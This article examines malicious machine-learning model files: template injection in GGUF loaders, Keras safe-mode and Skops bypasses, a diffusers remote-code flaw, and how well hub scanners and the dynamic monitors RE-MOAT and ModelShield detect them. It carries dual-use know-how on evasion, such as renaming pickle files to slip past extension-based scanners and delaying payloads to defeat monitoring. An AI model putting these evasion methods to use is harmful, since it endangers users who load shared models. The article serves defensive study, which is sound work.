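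An ordinary Jinja2 template can use the attributes and methods of Python objects, and a malicious one can use them to reach functions that run system commands. Jinja2 offers a sandboxed mode that blocks this. The attack is far more reliable than a heap overflow because it doesn't depend on how the program arranges its memory or where the operating system loads the program. OSV rates the flaw 9.6 (Critical).

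Other developers later made the same mistake. The Hacker News (2026) connects CVE-2024-34359 with flaws in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models on servers. vLLM's developers fixed theirs in late 2025. The CERT Coordination Center (2026) published the SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in April 2026, and found that SGLang ran templates without a sandbox when handling requests to rank documents. It recommended Jinja2's sandboxed mode but had received no response or patch from SGLang's developers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so the developers have probably fixed the flaw since.

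These flaws show why "data-only" is a risky description of GGUF. A user can't tell from the format alone whether the program reading a file runs the file's template in a sandbox.

### The 2023 audit of safetensors

Safetensors has a better record, partly because it does much less. A file contains the length of its header, then a JSON header giving each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, then the numbers themselves. The main library is written in Rust, which normally prevents the kind of memory error found in ggml.

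Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library before making safetensors their default format. The results, which Hugging Face announced in May 2023, included no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. The auditors found unclear points in the format's specification and missing checks that let someone build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, so that one program could read it as harmless weights and another as something else. The developers fixed these problems, and the format now forbids gaps between tensors where someone could hide other data.

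An audit can't prove that a program has no flaws, and this one covered the library as it stood in 2023. Still, the auditors were looking for the kind of error that Databricks and Talos found in ggml a year later, and they had much less code to check because the format is small.

### Python code shipped beside the weights

A repository with safe weights may also contain Python code. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image-generating models, is meant to load such code only if the user has set `trust_remote_code`. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three CVEs that let a malicious repository run code without that consent. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get code past the check. Version 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

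## Scanner tests, hub measurements and a user survey

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on each model's page, so its scanners could warn users about a malicious model even if Keras would run the code inside. Digregorio and colleagues tested this by uploading their own demonstration files, with Hugging Face's permission. They waited several weeks after the flaws became public, which gave the scanner companies time to respond.

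### Malicious and harmless files on Hugging Face

Each malicious file opened a command shell, and the researchers did not disguise it. For comparison, they uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, a Lambda layer that did nothing, or no Lambda layer, each in both H5 and `.keras` format.

They also uploaded three attacks on Skops, a JSON-based format for scikit-learn models that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a secure alternative to pickle. Before loading a Skops file, the user reviews a list of the types in it that Skops doesn't already trust. In two of the attacks, this list showed a harmless-looking name while the file reached a dangerous function. The third was a pickle file with a `.skops` extension, which one Skops tool loaded without warning.

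Four scanners checked the files. Picklescan, which looks for dangerous content in pickle files, and ClamAV, a general antivirus program, detected none of the attacks. The other two are from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function from outside Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras function that switches safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
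| Malicious Lambda layer, H5 (CVE-2025-9905) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Hugging Face uses the most severe result as its final label. This made up for JFrog's failure to catch the first Keras attack, but it also labelled harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe". For `.keras` files with Lambda layers, Protect AI's scanner flagged the harmless layer and passed the malicious one.

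The most worrying result is that Hugging Face labeled the two Skops files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format. Picklescan relied on file extensions, so it also missed the malicious pickle file when the researchers renamed it `.skops` or `.keras`, though it detected the same file when they renamed it `.pkl` or `.h5`.

The test was too small to give reliable error rates, but each scanner made mistakes on simple files. The companies may have improved their scanners since. JFrog advertises that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from Hugging Face's other scanners, but it also produced false alarms in this test.

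### Flagging every Lambda layer or only known attacks

A scanner that flags every Lambda layer will catch all the malicious ones in files it can read, but will also flag the harmless ones. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 Lambda layers on Hugging Face and 15 models that used such layers maliciously. If each layer was in a different model, flagging them all would have produced 57 false alarms. Users who see that many may start to ignore the warnings. The rule also misses any attack that doesn't need a Lambda layer, such as CVE-2025-1550.

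A scanner that looks for known attacks raises fewer false alarms, but someone has to discover an attack before the scanner's developer can add it. Protect AI had an advantage with CVE-2025-1550 because a researcher had reported the flaw through huntr, which the company runs. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, its scanner was flagging affected models before the flaw became public. JFrog's scanner still missed the attack weeks after the disclosure.

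Attackers can also test their files on publicly available scanners before uploading them. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four scanners on 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, all in pickle-related formats. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, caught 12, Picklescan 23, Fickling 33, and ModelAudit 38. ModelScan and Picklescan caught the fewest partly because their lists of dangerous functions left out some that can contact other computers.

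A scanner can avoid some of these errors by examining what a Lambda layer's code does. Zhao and colleagues' tool, MalHug, converts the bytecode back into readable Python and traces how data moves through it, so it can distinguish a layer that halves its input from one that collects information about the computer and sends it to a third party.

### Watching what a model does

All these scanners are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (June 2026), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues proposed running the model and watching what it does to the computer. Their tool, RE-MOAT, monitors system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

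Ordinary programs differ so much that it is hard to say which actions are suspicious. Models are more predictable because the framework, such as Keras, does most of the work. Loading a Keras model mainly involves reading files from the Python installation and the model's own folder, so a model that connects to another computer stands out. RE-MOAT uses this as follows:

1. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded what each one did. They checked every new kind of action by hand before adding it to a list of permitted actions. There is a separate list for each framework and stage of use, such as loading or making predictions, with between 4 and 21 entries.
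2. When RE-MOAT tests a model, it first lets the framework finish its own setup, so that the setup doesn't look like the model's behavior.
3. It starts recording just before the command that loads or runs the model and stops just after.
4. It translates each system call into an action, such as reading a particular file, and reports any action that is not on the list.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration files in the first test. Of these, 23 exploited eight published flaws, seven of them in Keras, and four used TensorAbuse. The other four exploited the flaw in `TFSMLayer`, which was not yet public. The researchers had noticed it while using RE-MOAT to study harmless models with that layer. They had written no rules for particular flaws and had turned safe mode off, so RE-MOAT had to detect the attacks by their behavior.

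The researchers then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The researchers did not check the files it passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They also left out 10,815 files that needed additional software and did not test what the models did after loading.

The third test used 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study, and the result depends on what counts as malicious. By the earlier study's standard, 80 were malicious and RE-MOAT missed 21, or 26%. Digregorio and colleagues argue that those 21 are harmless: 18 only print a message, and the others fail or never run their malicious code. By this stricter standard, RE-MOAT caught all 59 malicious models. It raised no false alarms under either standard, while ModelScan raised 16 under the original and 35 under the stricter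 one. The stricter standard makes sense for protecting a user's computer, but hub operators may still want to know about a model that runs code just to print a message.

Ali and Case built a similar tool, ModelShield, which looks for 195 patterns of harmful behavior instead of reporting everything unexpected. On almost the same set of models, it also raised no false alarms but missed 37 of 84 malicious files. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful when they ran, and some needed Windows or software that wasn't installed. A static scanner can still find the code in such files.

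The drawback is that static scanners raise false alarms. When Ali and Case ran several of them on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, the scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. The researchers recommend using both methods. ModelShield typically takes about 12 seconds per model, which is slower than ModelScan's two or so but still fast enough for a hub to use.

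An attacker could get past either tool with code that waits before acting or runs only on certain inputs. RE-MOAT has no defense against code that detects monitoring, although its developers knew of no malicious model that tried this. Neither team tested GGUF files. Ali and Case warn that a malformed file can crash the program reading it without leaving a recognizable pattern of system calls, so their method may miss attacks that exploit memory errors like those in GGUF parsers.

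### How many malicious models are there?

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face with 705,991 models. They found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or related formats and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that posed no direct harm.

The hub had 17,739 Keras files, compared with about 363,000 in pickle-based formats. About one Keras file in 1,200 was malicious, compared with one in 4,800 for pickle, though 15 malicious Keras files are too few for a firm comparison. The number of Lambda layers may be higher than 72, because MalHug looked for them in H5 files and SavedModels but apparently not in `.keras` files. The researchers considered GGUF safe from code injection and did not examine it.

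The most recent figures come from Ali and Case, who scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. All 41 malicious models they found were on Hugging Face, and none was a Keras model. But only about 1,200 of the models they scanned were in TensorFlow or Keras formats. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, that many Keras files would include about one malicious file, so finding none is weak evidence that the threat has declined. ModelShield did not support GGUF.

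Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found another 105 malicious models, whose formats they do not list. They describe only four of the models they found in the two periods as real-world malware. One was a PyTorch file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days before ModelShield found it, though a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the file.

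Protect AI reported a much larger figure of 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face as of April 1, 2025, an average of almost seven per model. The figure measures risk rather than attacks, because the company flags any model that could run arbitrary code, whatever the author intended. A harmless Lambda layer can therefore count as an issue. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run code, which is also a measure of risk.

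None of these studies identifies anyone whose computer was compromised by a Keras or GGUF file. The 15 Keras models are the closest evidence, because they show that people have uploaded malicious Lambda layers to a public hub. Digregorio and colleagues do not say whether any of the 23 malicious files that RE-MOAT found were Keras models.

### Old versions of Keras

Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras from March 5 to March 26, 2025, the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0, which fixed CVE-2025-1550. The new version was downloaded most, followed by two releases from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. No other release in the version 3 series passed 500,000.

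Both older releases are still vulnerable to malicious H5 files, though not to CVE-2025-1550. Download counts exaggerate the number of people at risk, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly and many users never load a stranger's model.

### How safe mode affects users' confidence

The same researchers surveyed 62 people, whom they found through social media and by contacting professionals directly. They analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields. They did not tell respondents that the survey was about security, so that people would raise the subject only if it concerned them.

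Participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them. Two of the programs used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. Another two used PyTorch, one with and one without `weights_only`, a setting that restricts what a pickle file can load.

| Program | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
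| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the extra confidence in safe mode is justified, but worry about code execution almost disappeared even though safe mode has been bypassed repeatedly. Of the eight participants who were still worried, four worked in cybersecurity and the other four were among the 44 participants who did not.

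The name probably contributes to this. With the protective setting off, both the Keras and PyTorch programs can run an attacker's code, yet far fewer people worried about PyTorch. The name `safe_mode` suggests danger when the option is off and safety when it is on, while `weights_only` sounds like a technical detail. But the survey can't separate the effect of the name from other differences. For example, the researchers told participants that with `weights_only` on, they would have to get the model's code separately.

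The difference between the two Keras ratings is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹). This finding applies only to the respondents, and the researchers call their results indicative, not representative of all machine learning users. The survey also measured what respondents said about a program on a page, which may differ from what they do at work.

Similarly, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with a built-in scanner, such as Hugging Face. Few users are likely to know that a "Safe" label can also mean that no scanner could read the file.
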